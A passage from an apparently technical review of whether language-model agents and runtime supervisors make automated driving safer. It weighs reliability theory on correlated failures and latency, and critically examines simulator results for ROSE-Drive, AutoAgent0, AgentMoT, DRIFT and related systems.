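A majority vote of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because the majority was wrong.

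### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never speak to each other write programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. If you pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

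average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence gives only the first term. The two agree when the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails, and a tenth of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. The average failure rate is one in a thousand, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on one in a million inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

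In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the target is less than one failure in a billion. If programs failed independently, a vote of five would reach the target. It takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others to the degree they assume. They also show that if most programs get an input wrong, adding more programs makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. They had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size.

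Driving scenes vary a lot in difficulty. Low sun, heavy spray and a pedestrian half hidden behind a van are hard for almost any component to interpret. If the base stack's harmful plans mostly come from such scenes, d depends on how well the agent performs in them, and its average performance across all scenes is a poor guide to d.

A component that works differently from the rest of the system may fail on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and shows that deliberately using different development methods lowers the chance of joint failure. This is the best theoretical argument for using a language model as the added agent, since language models work so differently from conventional planners. The argument is weaker if the base stack is also built on a vision-language model.

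### What shared perception does to d

Different reasoning doesn't help if the components reason from the same wrong information. This applies to the road works interpreter that never receives the officer's gesture and to Azarafza and colleagues' four voting agents.

Suppose half of the harmful plans come from perception errors and the agent uses the same perception output. If it catches none of those plans and 90% of the rest, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the break-even f halves to 0.00045. The agent with f = 0.0005, which cut the risk from 10 harms per million to 6 when d was 0.9, now raises it to 10.5, even though its reasoning is unchanged.

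Aircraft designers deal with this by using instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, an approach Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. The equivalent in a car would be an agent that uses raw camera images or radar while the planner relies on an object list derived from lidar. An agent that uses raw camera images avoids the object detector's errors but not the camera's, so glare can still cause both the agent and the planner to fail if the detector uses the same camera.

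### Language models that make the same mistakes

A developer whose agent shares the base stack's blind spots might add several models from different companies, but recent measurements suggest that this helps less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

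The best single model can also be more accurate than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they sometimes outvoted the models that were right.

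One way to express the loss is as an effective number of independent votes. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With six voters and a correlation of 0.42, this gives about 1.9 independent votes. Adding voters never raises the number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.4 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers when they judged which of two answers was better, and found that six of them provided 1.88 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided about two and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Correlations are even higher in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models, one of them the old GPT-4o, compared with a typical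 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The right kind of variety among models does help. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters) to the six leading models, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the extra independence came from models that were less accurate judges than the leading ones.

All of these tests used text rather than traffic scenes. They also compared language models with each other, whereas d depends on a language model and a driving stack, which may have less in common. The tests are strong evidence against treating three agreeing models as three confirmations, but only indirect evidence about how often an agent would miss what the base stack missed.

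A developer can measure d directly, but harmful plans are rare. At p = 0.00001, it takes about 10 million plans to find 100 harmful ones. At f = 0.0005, it takes only about 200,000 plans to find 100 needless interventions. The developer can therefore estimate f fairly well, but d remains close to a guess, and a guess that assumes independence will usually be too high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require. Staging hazards in a simulator costs less, but the people who stage them have to guess where the base stack will fail.

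### Complexity and vigilance

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to recover, some accidents come from combinations of small failures that nobody foresaw. A backup is one more part that can interact with the others, so a safety device can create new ways for an accident to happen. Knight and Leveson similarly note in a footnote that redundant hardware can lower a system's reliability because it adds components.

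The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is a B-52 bomber that circled over Greenland in 1968 to confirm that the early-warning radar at Thule was still there. The plane caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The plane was a backup for the warning system, but its crash could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. Sagan later added that redundancy changes how people behave. Each person may assume that someone else will catch a problem, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

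Knight and Leveson's reply quotes Avizienis, an advocate of N-version programming, suggesting that combining programs that had not gone through verification and validation testing might cut costs while raising reliability. For a car, the equivalent would be a team that tests its planner less because an agent checks the planner's output. Less testing would raise p, which the break-even condition assumes is fixed. In the example with d = 0.9 and f = 0.0005, p could rise to five times its original value before the car was no safer than it had been without the agent. With d = 0.5, any increase in p would make the car less safe than before.

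Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reply that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. In their account, redundancy works when people cross-check one another, train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. Patel and colleagues apply the idea to software agents, arguing that errors will happen but need not disable the system.

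That borrowing goes too far, because the research is about trained crews who notice when a colleague is struggling, and a second language model doesn't have those habits. The reply applies better to the developer, who can investigate every intervention and fix the planner fault behind it. If the developer does this, the agent lowers p over time, which is the opposite of what Sagan feared.

Aircraft makers have also disagreed about whether the benefits of independence outweigh its drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used separately developed software on the A320, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against errors in the requirements.

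### The cost of time

A car keeps moving while an agent thinks. The distance is speed multiplied by time:

| Time the agent takes | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 27.8 m | 55.6 m |

A car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 55 metres from 100 km/h. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car stops with 6 metres to spare if it brakes at once, but hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h if it first waits one second for an agent's output.

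Delay enters the break-even condition in different ways depending on the design. If the base stack waits for the agent before acting, every plan arrives late, including the safe ones, and the added risk c goes on the cost side:

pd > (1 − p)fh + c.

In the example with f = 0.0005, the agent prevents a net 4 harms per million plans, so the benefit is gone if waiting adds 4 harms per million.

If the base stack keeps driving while the agent runs, c is close to zero, but d must be the share of harmful plans that the agent corrects in time. That share varies with the hazard. An agent that takes two seconds may be useful for road works 200 metres ahead, which a car doing 100 km/h reaches in just over seven seconds. The same agent's d is zero for a child who steps out 20 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h, because the car covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds.

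## Simulator experiments with orchestrators and runtime supervisors

Researchers have started to measure the quantities in the break-even condition in closed-loop simulation. Three systems from late 2026, all tested in CARLA, differ in where they put the added agent. ROSE-Drive has an orchestrator that shares the driving with an existing model. AutoAgent0 checks the model's planned trajectories and looks for an alternative when none passes. AgentMoT moves the choice of tasks into the driving model.

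### One merge in ROSE-Drive

ROSE-Drive leaves the driving model's weights frozen. Huang and colleagues tried it with the models AutoMoT, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive. The orchestrator divides control into three channels (navigation targets, steering and speed), and a new task can't take a channel from its current owner.

Geometric rules list possible relations between the car and its surroundings, and the two-billion-parameter VLM selects the ones that call for a task. The skill that carries out the task is ordinary planning code for negotiating with traffic, passing an obstacle, obeying traffic rules or adjusting the route. Each skill has a contract that states what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The contract covers when the skill applies, which channels it needs, what it outputs, when its job is complete and when the model is ready to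 take over again.

In one recorded run, the car has to join a stream of traffic:

- **11.05 seconds:** The VLM proposes a traffic task. The skill takes charge of the speed, and the car waits for a gap.
- **13.05 seconds:** The car joins the stream. The model supplies the steering and the skill supplies the speed.
- **17.05 seconds:** The VLM no longer proposes the task. The car is doing 39 km/h, the model has a speed cap of 35 km/h, and the model's output is full braking. The orchestrator keeps the skill in charge.
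- **17.45 seconds:** The handover checks pass. A handover is the transfer of control over part of the driving from one component to another. The model now drives on trial, while the task still owns the channels and can take them back.
- **17.65 seconds:** The orchestrator accepts the trial and releases the task.

The skill chooses its speed by predicting where other vehicles will be over the next eight seconds and searching for a speed profile that either clears the traffic or leaves room to stop before reaching it.

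The handover checks include a minimum gap to the vehicles in front and behind. For a rear vehicle at speed v₁ and a front vehicle at speed v₂, the gap must be at least

v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂).

Here ρ is a response time of 0.6 seconds, during which the rear vehicle may still accelerate at a = 2 metres per second squared. The rear vehicle then brakes at b₁ = 4 metres per second squared and the front one at b₂ = 6. If both are travelling at 10 metres per second, the required gap is 13.7 metres. A trial can last up to two seconds, but this one took only 0.2, so it gives little evidence of how the model will handle what comes next.

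At 17.05 seconds, the skill kept driving although the model proposed full braking. That was probably right here, because a car that brakes hard just after joining a stream of traffic may be hit from behind. But the skills can override the VLM's proposals in other situations too, subject only to a final safety filter that can brake or limit the speed. If the model brakes for a hazard that the orchestrator has missed, this filter is the last protection. It relies on the same tracked objects as the skills, along with lidar measurements that may reveal something the detector missed. AutoMoT and the orchestrator also start from the same camera and lidar features, so one perception error can mislead both.

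### Where the gains come from

ROSE-Drive was tested on version 0.0.3 of Bench2Drive, which has 220 CARLA routes covering 44 types of interaction. It raised AutoMoT's driving score from 89.68 to 97.71, SimLingo's from 85.07 to 95.20, and TransFuser++'s from 84.21 to 96.09. AutoMoT's score with ROSE-Drive was slightly higher than the 97.02 of PDM-Lite, which reads the true positions of all road users from the simulator.

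These totals include routes that the developers had used to find and fix faults. Huang and colleagues also report AutoMoT's results separately for development routes and held-out ones:

| Test set | Routes | DS, AutoMoT alone | DS with ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive 0.0.3, development | 82 | 76.31 | 97.37 |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.3, held out | 138 | 97.63 | 97.91 |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.4, development | 60 | 76.76 | 95.62 |
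| Bench2Drive 0.0.4, held out | 160 | 87.16 | 98.43 |
| Fail2Drive (unusual hazards), development | 68 | 65.63 | 78.99 |
| Fail2Drive, held out | 132 | 79.46 | 91.75 |
| Longest6 (long routes), held out | 36 | 25 | 52 |

On version 0.0.3, about 98% of the gain comes from the development routes, so the eight-point overall gain mostly measures how well the developers fixed problems they already knew about. The held-out routes gained 0.29 points, and their success rate stayed at 93.48%. This doesn't mean that ROSE-Drive fails on new routes, because the developers had picked many of the development routes for their difficulty, and AutoMoT had little left to gain on the rest.

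The better evidence comes from routes where the model was weak and nobody had tuned the system. Huang and colleagues took the system they had built on version 0.0.3 and ran it unchanged on all 220 routes of version 0.0.4. AutoMoT's DS rose from 84.3 to 95.1, although the new routes have the same 44 types of interaction as the old ones. They never used Longest6 for development, and DS on that benchmark rose from 25 to 36, 44 and then 52 over three stages. Between stages, coding agents revised the skills and the orchestrator's rules while all the models stayed fixed.

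On Longest6, dividing DS by the share of the route completed gives a rough average penalty factor, which rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The car therefore got further with fewer or milder infractions, but the final version still lost over 40% of its possible score to infractions.

SimLingo's gains are harder to interpret because it normally drives with cameras alone, while ROSE-Drive gives the orchestrator a perception module that also uses lidar. The increase from 85.07 to 95.20 therefore reflects both better sensing and orchestration. SimLingo's improvement on Longest6, from 36 at the first stage to 47 at the third, is easier to interpret because the sensors stayed the same.

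### Removing one part at a time

Huang and colleagues then changed parts of the system and ran each version once on 62 routes from Bench2Drive 0.0.3. They chose one route for each type of interaction and 18 more on which AutoMoT does badly.

| Version | DS | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.77 | 60 |
| Model handles cruising and following | 95.68 | 55 |
| Direct handover | 95.20 | 55 |
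| Updates on a fixed schedule | 94.75 | 53 |
| Decision trees replace the VLM | 92.11 | 50 |
| AutoMoT with perception and safety filter only | 86.97 | 41 |
| Skills take over the whole vehicle | 84.47 | 41 |
| AutoMoT alone | 83.72 | 39 |
| Rule-based planner replaces AutoMoT | 71.83 | 27 |

To test whether the safety filter explains the gain, one version uses only perception and the filter. This version scores 3.25 points higher than AutoMoT, but the car still collides with vehicles 17 times on 16 routes. The filter can only brake or limit speed, so it can't pick a gap in traffic or steer around an obstacle.

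Replacing the VLM with decision trees tests whether task selection needs a VLM. The trees recover 5.1 of the 12.8 points between the filter-only version and the full system, and the VLM adds the other 7.7. But the trees are shallow and were trained only on PDM-Lite's driving data, whereas GPT-6 had reviewed the VLM's training labels, so some of the 7.7 points may come from better labels.

In whole-vehicle takeover, an active skill controls all three channels, so the model can't steer while the skill sets the speed. The score falls by 15 points, which Huang and colleagues present as evidence for combining the model and the skill. But in the takeover version, the rule-based planner supplies any missing path or speed, and that planner scored only 71.83 when it replaced AutoMoT. Its weakness could explain much of the loss.

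Direct handover is the cleanest comparison because it keeps the same skills and changes only how control returns to the model. The model takes over as soon as the task is complete, without readiness checks or a trial. This version had four collisions with vehicles on three routes, and the full system had none. The result supports the idea that delegation creates a new point of failure when control changes hands, but it is a small result. If the two versions were equally likely to collide, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that direct handover did worse on all three of those routes.

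Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.35 to 8.52 points for the full system's advantage over direct handover. They calculated it by resampling the routes, so it accounts for the choice of routes but not for variation between runs on the same route.

AutoMoT failed on 23 of the 62 routes in this comparison, but on only nine of the 138 held-out routes in the main test. Unless its results changed between runs, at least 14 of the 23 failures were on routes the developers had worked on. The score of 99.77 is therefore a poor guide to how the full system would do on unfamiliar routes.

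The developers also found that the orchestrator could start tasks in the wrong order, a failure that can't occur with AutoMoT alone because it has no tasks to order. Suppose another car partly blocks the lane just before a junction. If the crossing task starts first, it reserves the channels that the passing task needs, and the passing task can't take them back. The developers added a rule that delays the crossing task when there is room to finish passing before the junction.

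### Faster on most steps, slower on the worst

ROSE-Drive skips the driving model on more than 71% of control steps on Longest6, mostly by following an earlier plan or a skill, or by holding the car at a stop. This reduces the typical computing time but lengthens the slowest steps, partly because the VLM runs periodically:

| Driving model | Median, alone | Median with ROSE-Drive | 90th percentile, alone | 90th percentile with ROSE-Drive |
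|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 521 ms | 103 ms | 660 ms | 840 ms |
| AutoMoT | 171 ms | 107 ms | 180 ms | 340 ms |

Huang and colleagues measured step times separately from the driving runs, on a desktop graphics card. One step in ten took longer than 840 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 miles an hour travels 15 metres. Each control step covers only 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so even the median is too slow for that rate. For the driving runs, the researchers used CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulation waits for the agent's command before it moves on. The driving scores therefore give little information about what happens when a command is late.

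### AutoAgent0: checking plans and recovering

*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor that leaves the driving model in charge as long as one of its plans passes a fixed check. If none passes, a VLM picks from up to 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or going round an obstacle. Ordinary code turns the choice into trajectories and checks those too. If they all fail, the VLM receives the reasons and tries again. The car brakes if no trajectory has passed when the retry limit is reached.

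The check gives each plan a score of

C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L)/12.

C is 0 if the plan leads to a predicted collision and 1 otherwise. D is 1 in a lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the plan comes too close to a pedestrian. T is 1 if the car keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision, E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the car ends up near the middle of a lane. A plan passes at 0.43, so one that leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle can still pass with a score of 7/12, or 0.58, if it makes good progress and ends up near the middle of a lane.

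Tightening the threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 and then 0.84 cut collisions on 34 routes from two to one to none, but the number of routes on which the car ran out of time rose from two to eight to twelve. Both d and f in the break-even condition therefore rose.

Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2, on all 200 routes of Fail2Drive:

| Version | DS | Success rate | Collisions per route |
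|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the fixed check, braking if no plan passes | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected picture of the scene | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The fixed check and the brake account for most of the reduction in collisions. Recovery planning then raises DS by four points but nearly triples the collision rate, because the car tries to get past blockages instead of waiting behind them. A reader who looked only at DS would think the last version was the safest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and progress.

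Weaker driving models gained more from the supervisor. DS on Fail2Drive rose by 23.0 points for UniAD, 13.5 for SparseDriveV2 and 1.9 for BridgeDrive, the strongest of the three. This fits the prediction that a good base stack leaves an added agent less to correct. But better sensing explains part of the difference, since UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras and the supervisor also has lidar. BridgeDrive, the only model both groups tested on Fail2Drive, scored slightly higher with ROSE-Drive (90.3) than with AutoAgent0 (88.7), but ROSE-Drive's developers had used 68 of the 200 routes to revise it.

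Liu and colleagues also compared AutoAgent0 with six other runtime monitors on 160 routes. SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.8% of the routes. Adding AutoAgent0 raised the success rate to 83.8%, while each of the six alternatives lowered it, to between 46.3% and 61.3%. The alternative with the highest DS, 69.5 compared with AutoAgent0's 80.7, brakes when the car violates a safe distance.

The setup of the comparison seems to favour AutoAgent0 in two ways. Each alternative could replace the model's plan only with one that scored higher on AutoAgent0's formula, which rewards progress. In one run with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance monitor called for braking, but the original plan scored higher, so the car drove on and later collided. The alternatives that used a language model, two versions of a system called AESOP, also had to get an answer within one second of simulated time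 or the car braked, while AutoAgent0 had no such limit.

In a second simulator, NavSafe-∞, AutoAgent0 raised the DS of three driving models by 12.4 to 26.1 points. Comfort, the share of driving without harsh acceleration or turning, fell from 93–98 to 72–79. Driving efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, fell by 2 to 3%.

The delays are a bigger obstacle to real use. Recovery requests to Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main experiments, took a median of 4.18 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 58 metres. Liu and colleagues say the safety gains do not demonstrate real-time protection because the simulator paused during each request.

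A car already stopped behind a blockage can wait, as it can at the officer's red light. But SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 triggered recovery about 20 times per kilometre. If each trigger led to one request, the waits would total about 85 seconds per kilometre, more than the 72 seconds needed to drive that distance at 50 km/h.

### AgentMoT: task selection inside the model

*AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) builds task selection into the driving model. It comes from the same laboratory and lead author as ROSE-Drive, so neither system is an independent check on the other.

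AgentMoT can plan directly from the sensors, with added language reasoning, or with both language reasoning and a prediction of how the scene will change. A small network called the router picks one of these three methods for each plan. Planning takes 39 milliseconds on average with the first method and 176 with the third. The language-reasoning part of the model also chooses between normal driving and a skill, and a small classifier decides whether a new event justifies running that part again.

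AgentMoT scored 94.48 on Bench2Drive 0.0.3 and 92.33 on 0.0.4. ROSE-Drive scored higher, at 97.71 and 97.66, but AgentMoT's developers kept their training routes separate from the 220 test routes. A fairer comparison uses the version of ROSE-Drive that its developers froze before working on 0.0.4, which scored 95.1 with AutoMoT. ROSE-Drive, the outside orchestrator, still leads by less than three points, but the two systems use different driving models.

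With skills disabled, the router scored 89.70 on version 0.0.3, compared with 87.91 for the best single planner. Adding skills and the agent that selects them raised the score to 94.48. Choosing between planners helps less when they fail on the same routes. At least one of the three planners failed on 61 of 139 training routes, and all three failed on 32 of those 61. This is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described, in which the same inputs are hard for every system.

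The call records show how often an agent's advice changes anything, which is rarely measured. Before the developers added the classifier, 72.4% of 40,042 calls returned nothing new or confirmed the existing choice. Another 7.4% changed the accepted skill or its target, and 6.6% produced only proposals that the surrounding code rejected. On recorded calls, the classifier skipped 36% and kept 959 of the 1,002 that had changed or tried to change a task.

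Some calls were valuable, however. When the sensors detected a vehicle approaching from behind, AgentMoT could compare front and rear camera images to decide whether it was an emergency vehicle. On the five routes where the car had to give way to an emergency vehicle, this check raised the mean DS to 100, from 70 with a rule based on perception alone. Across a set of 60 routes, removing all event-triggered calls reduced DS from 95.09 to 92.57.

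AgentMoT only partly replaces an outside orchestrator, because code outside the network still lists the available skills, checks each choice, and forces a new decision when the current task conflicts with what the sensors detect. The two designs differ in where they choose a task and when they reconsider it, but in both, ordinary code can reject the choice.

### What a simulator score can establish

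A closed-loop simulator can run two versions of a system through the same hazards, which no road test can do safely. It can show which version handles those hazards better and expose faults such as full braking after a merge. A design that collides in simulation during a handover of control needs fixing before it goes on a road, though the absence of collisions doesn't prove that a design is safe.

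Scores vary a lot even within one simulator. The same frozen AutoMoT scores 89.68 on Bench2Drive 0.0.3, 84.32 on Bench2Drive 0.0.4, 74.8 on Fail2Drive and 25 on Longest6. Some of the spread comes from route length and scoring rules, but no single score describes how well AutoMoT drives. Real cameras, weather and drivers also differ from the simulated ones in all four test sets, and ROSE-Drive's perception modules were trained on CARLA data.

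The tests are also far too small to measure rare events. Even with no collisions in 62 independent runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 5% per route. The routes are also full of staged hazards, and AutoMoT alone fails on a quarter of the Bench2Drive 0.0.3 routes. Such a test gives some idea of d, but little idea of whether the agent would help a production car that rarely fails. The 138 held-out routes where AutoMoT already drove well are closer to ordinary driving. ROSE-Drive did no visible harm there, but 138 routes are too few to detect a small rate of harmful interventions.

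DS also measures only the car being tested. *VehicleArena*, which uses a different traffic simulator, compares how surrounding vehicles fare when a language model drives one car and when the simulator's standard controller drives it. All nine models reduced the share of other vehicles that reached their destinations. GPT-5.6 Sol had no collisions of its own in 112 tasks, but averaged 11.4 km/h and reached its destination in only 20% of the single-agent tasks.

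## Experiments that switch language reasoning on and off

ROSE-Drive lost 7.7 points when decision trees replaced its VLM, but the trees were also trained on different labels. A cleaner test would keep the driving model fixed and switch only the language reasoning on and off. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a model that can drive with or without its language model.

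### One planner, with and without language

DRIFT's perception network turns camera and lidar data into a grid of features describing the area around the car. A small language model with 135 million parameters reads the features and writes a comment on what the car should do and why, such as staying stopped because of a pedestrian. A pooling step condenses the language model's internal state into 16 vectors, called reasoning tokens, which the planner takes as input along with the grid.

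A much smaller network learns to predict these 16 vectors directly from the grid, without producing text. Its outputs, called surrogate tokens, imitate the language model's tokens, so the same planner accepts either kind. Switching off the language model therefore changes one input and leaves the perception network and the planner unchanged.

On Bench2Drive, DRIFT averaged a driving score of 95.97 over three runs with the language model off and 97.03 with it running on every second frame. Surrogate tokens were used on the frames in between. The standard deviations between runs were 0.65 and 0.09, and resampling the routes gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 points for the gain. When the language model ran on every frame, DRIFT scored 96.06, about the same as with it off.

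More reasoning removed the benefit, which counts against the idea that the reasoning itself improves the driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of token complement each other, since the language model takes in more of the scene while the surrogate focuses on the car's own lane. That may be right, but they picked the every-second-frame setting because it scored best on this benchmark, and the gains at the other rates were within the variation between runs. They call the gain indicative, which seems fair.

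Most of the gain comes from 15 routes with manoeuvres such as unprotected left turns, where the car must find a gap in oncoming traffic. DS on those routes rose from 84.5 to 96.9, which accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.06-point gain. Either the language model helps the car negotiate with other traffic, or a handful of routes happened to go well. It would take tests on new left-turn routes to tell which.

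Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tried training the planner directly on the language model's tokens, but this made it drive worse, so they trained it only on surrogate tokens. As a result, the planner doesn't receive the language model's own tokens until the finished system drives.

Language seems to help during training too. A version of DRIFT with no language training scored 95.45. Pre-training it to answer questions about driving scenes raised the score to 95.94 with no language model running, and collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs. If it holds up, a developer could get part of the benefit of language without adding a component that can give late or wrong answers on the road.

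On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, each DRIFT planning step took 35 milliseconds without the language model and 172 milliseconds when the model ran at every step. Running the model did not measurably improve DRIFT's scores on recordings of real driving. On the main test of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans against recorded traffic, DRIFT scored 87.4 without the language model and 87.3 with it. In AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that uses real-world scenes, it scored 89.5 either way.

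SimLingo, one of the driving models that ROSE-Drive improved, gained nothing from language in its developers' tests, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues relay. It scored 85.94 on Bench2Drive without language and 85.07 with it, a difference smaller than the 0.95 standard deviation of the full model's score. The full model has about three times as many parameters as the language-free version. It also had plenty of room to improve, so a helpful language component should have raised its score.

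### Reasoning on every scene or only on some

Reasoning on every scene can also make some plans worse. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter VLM with a fast path and a slow path. The VLM outputs an action immediately on the fast path, but on the slow path it first fills in a fixed form covering road conditions, critical objects, available lanes and the intended action. Before the VLM generates any text, a small network called the Arbiter uses the image features to rate the scene's complexity and sends scenes it rates as complex to the slow path.

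Yang and colleagues tested this on 574 recorded NAVSIM scenes. A plan counted as correct only if it matched the reference on both steering (straight, left or right) and speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop).

| When the VLM reasons | Correct plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.87% | 402 ms |
| On every scene | 77.87% | 520 ms |
| When the Arbiter selects the slow path | 80.14% | 430 ms |

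This is planning accuracy on recorded data, not closed-loop driving, and Yang and colleagues themselves state that the results do not establish closed-loop performance.

Selective reasoning got 36 more scenes right than no reasoning and 13 more than constant reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the VLM sometimes over-reasons. In their example, the full reasoning describes a nonexistent hazard on a clear road, and the VLM chooses a needlessly cautious manoeuvre. This counts as a needless intervention in the break-even condition, so reasoning about ordinary scenes raises f. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, and a lead of 13 scenes is weak evidence for a general rule.

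The average time is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. People labelled 428 of the 574 scenes as complex, and the Arbiter missed 6.65% of those, so it should have sent at least 400 scenes to the slow path. At the speeds in the table, the average time would then be about 484 milliseconds, not the reported 430. The reported average is possible only if the VLM reasons much faster about complex scenes than about simple ones, which would be surprising.

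The Arbiter also adds a failure of its own, because it can skip the reasoning in a scene that needs it. Yang and colleagues tried the system on six sets of unusual scenes, with 96 to 108 scenes in each:

| Scenes | Complex scenes that the Arbiter missed | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zones | 16.73% | 66.84% |
| Night | 19.84% | 71.26% |
| Complex intersections | 20.46% | 69.38% |
| Dense urban traffic | 21.18% | 68.71% |
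| Rain or snow with low visibility | 33.76% | 59.72% |
| Scenes that depend on a traffic sign | 38.62% | 56.88% |

The Arbiter missed complex scenes most often in the two sets where the planner was also least accurate. Bad weather hides small obstacles from both the Arbiter and the planner, and a relevant sign may be tiny or at the edge of the image. The Arbiter uses features from the same vision encoder as the VLM, so this is a common-cause failure between an orchestrator and the component it assigns work to. Lowering the Arbiter's threshold would send more scenes to the slow path. On the NAVSIM scenes, a slightly lower threshold halved the share of complex scenes missed, to 3.42%, with almost no change in accuracy, but raised the average time to 471 milliseconds.

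### Planners with different weaknesses

Switching between two modes of one VLM can't correct for what that VLM misses in the image. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two planners that differ only in the network that turns the camera image into features. One uses a VLM adapted to driving and the other uses a vision-only network. The VLM generates no reasoning text, so the comparison concerns its visual features rather than its language reasoning.

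The VLM planner scored 90.80 out of 100 on NAVSIM's main measure, which combines collisions, staying on the road, safe time gaps, comfort and progress. The vision-only planner scored 88.88. Choosing the better of their two plans in every scene, with hindsight, would raise the score to 93.58, while choosing the best of six plans from the VLM planner alone would raise it to only 91.95. Adding one plan from the vision-only planner would therefore help more than adding five from the VLM planner. This supports the argument from reliability theory for combining different systems, although both planners use the same front camera.

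In 279 scenes, one planner's plan was almost perfect and the other's was nearly worthless. The vision-only planner did better in 55 of the 92 simple lane-keeping scenes. The VLM planner did better in 139 of the other 187, including 58 of 78 at intersections, 12 of 15 at work zones and all 12 with heavy clutter or hidden road users. These groups are small, but the results fit the idea that a VLM is most useful in scenes whose meaning is unclear, such as the road works with the police officer.

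The benefit depends on choosing the right plan without hindsight. Ang and colleagues first tried to choose using the planners' internal features, which raised the score only from 90.80 to 90.96. A trained scorer that rated the two proposed plans raised it to 91.75. When the scorer could also choose blends of the two, the score reached 92.10, achieving a little under half of the gain available with hindsight.

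A faster version runs the vision-only planner first and calls the VLM only when the scorer gives the first plan a low rating. It called the VLM in about 15% of scenes and scored 91.00, slightly better than the VLM planner alone, while the average time fell from about 280 milliseconds to 150. Running both planners in every scene still gives the best score, 92.10, so occasional calls save time here but reduce quality somewhat. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, selective reasoning beat constant reasoning. The scorer has an advantage over the Arbiter because it can evaluate an actual plan before deciding whether to call the VLM.

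### A navigator and a driver

*NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a large VLM called the Navigator and a small one called the Driver. The Navigator, whose weights stay frozen, describes the scene, recommends an action and gives a reason. The Driver has two billion parameters and learns to predict the car's path from the Navigator's text, a camera image, the car's motion and a command such as "slight left". The Navigator has authority only to inform and propose, so the Driver can disregard it.

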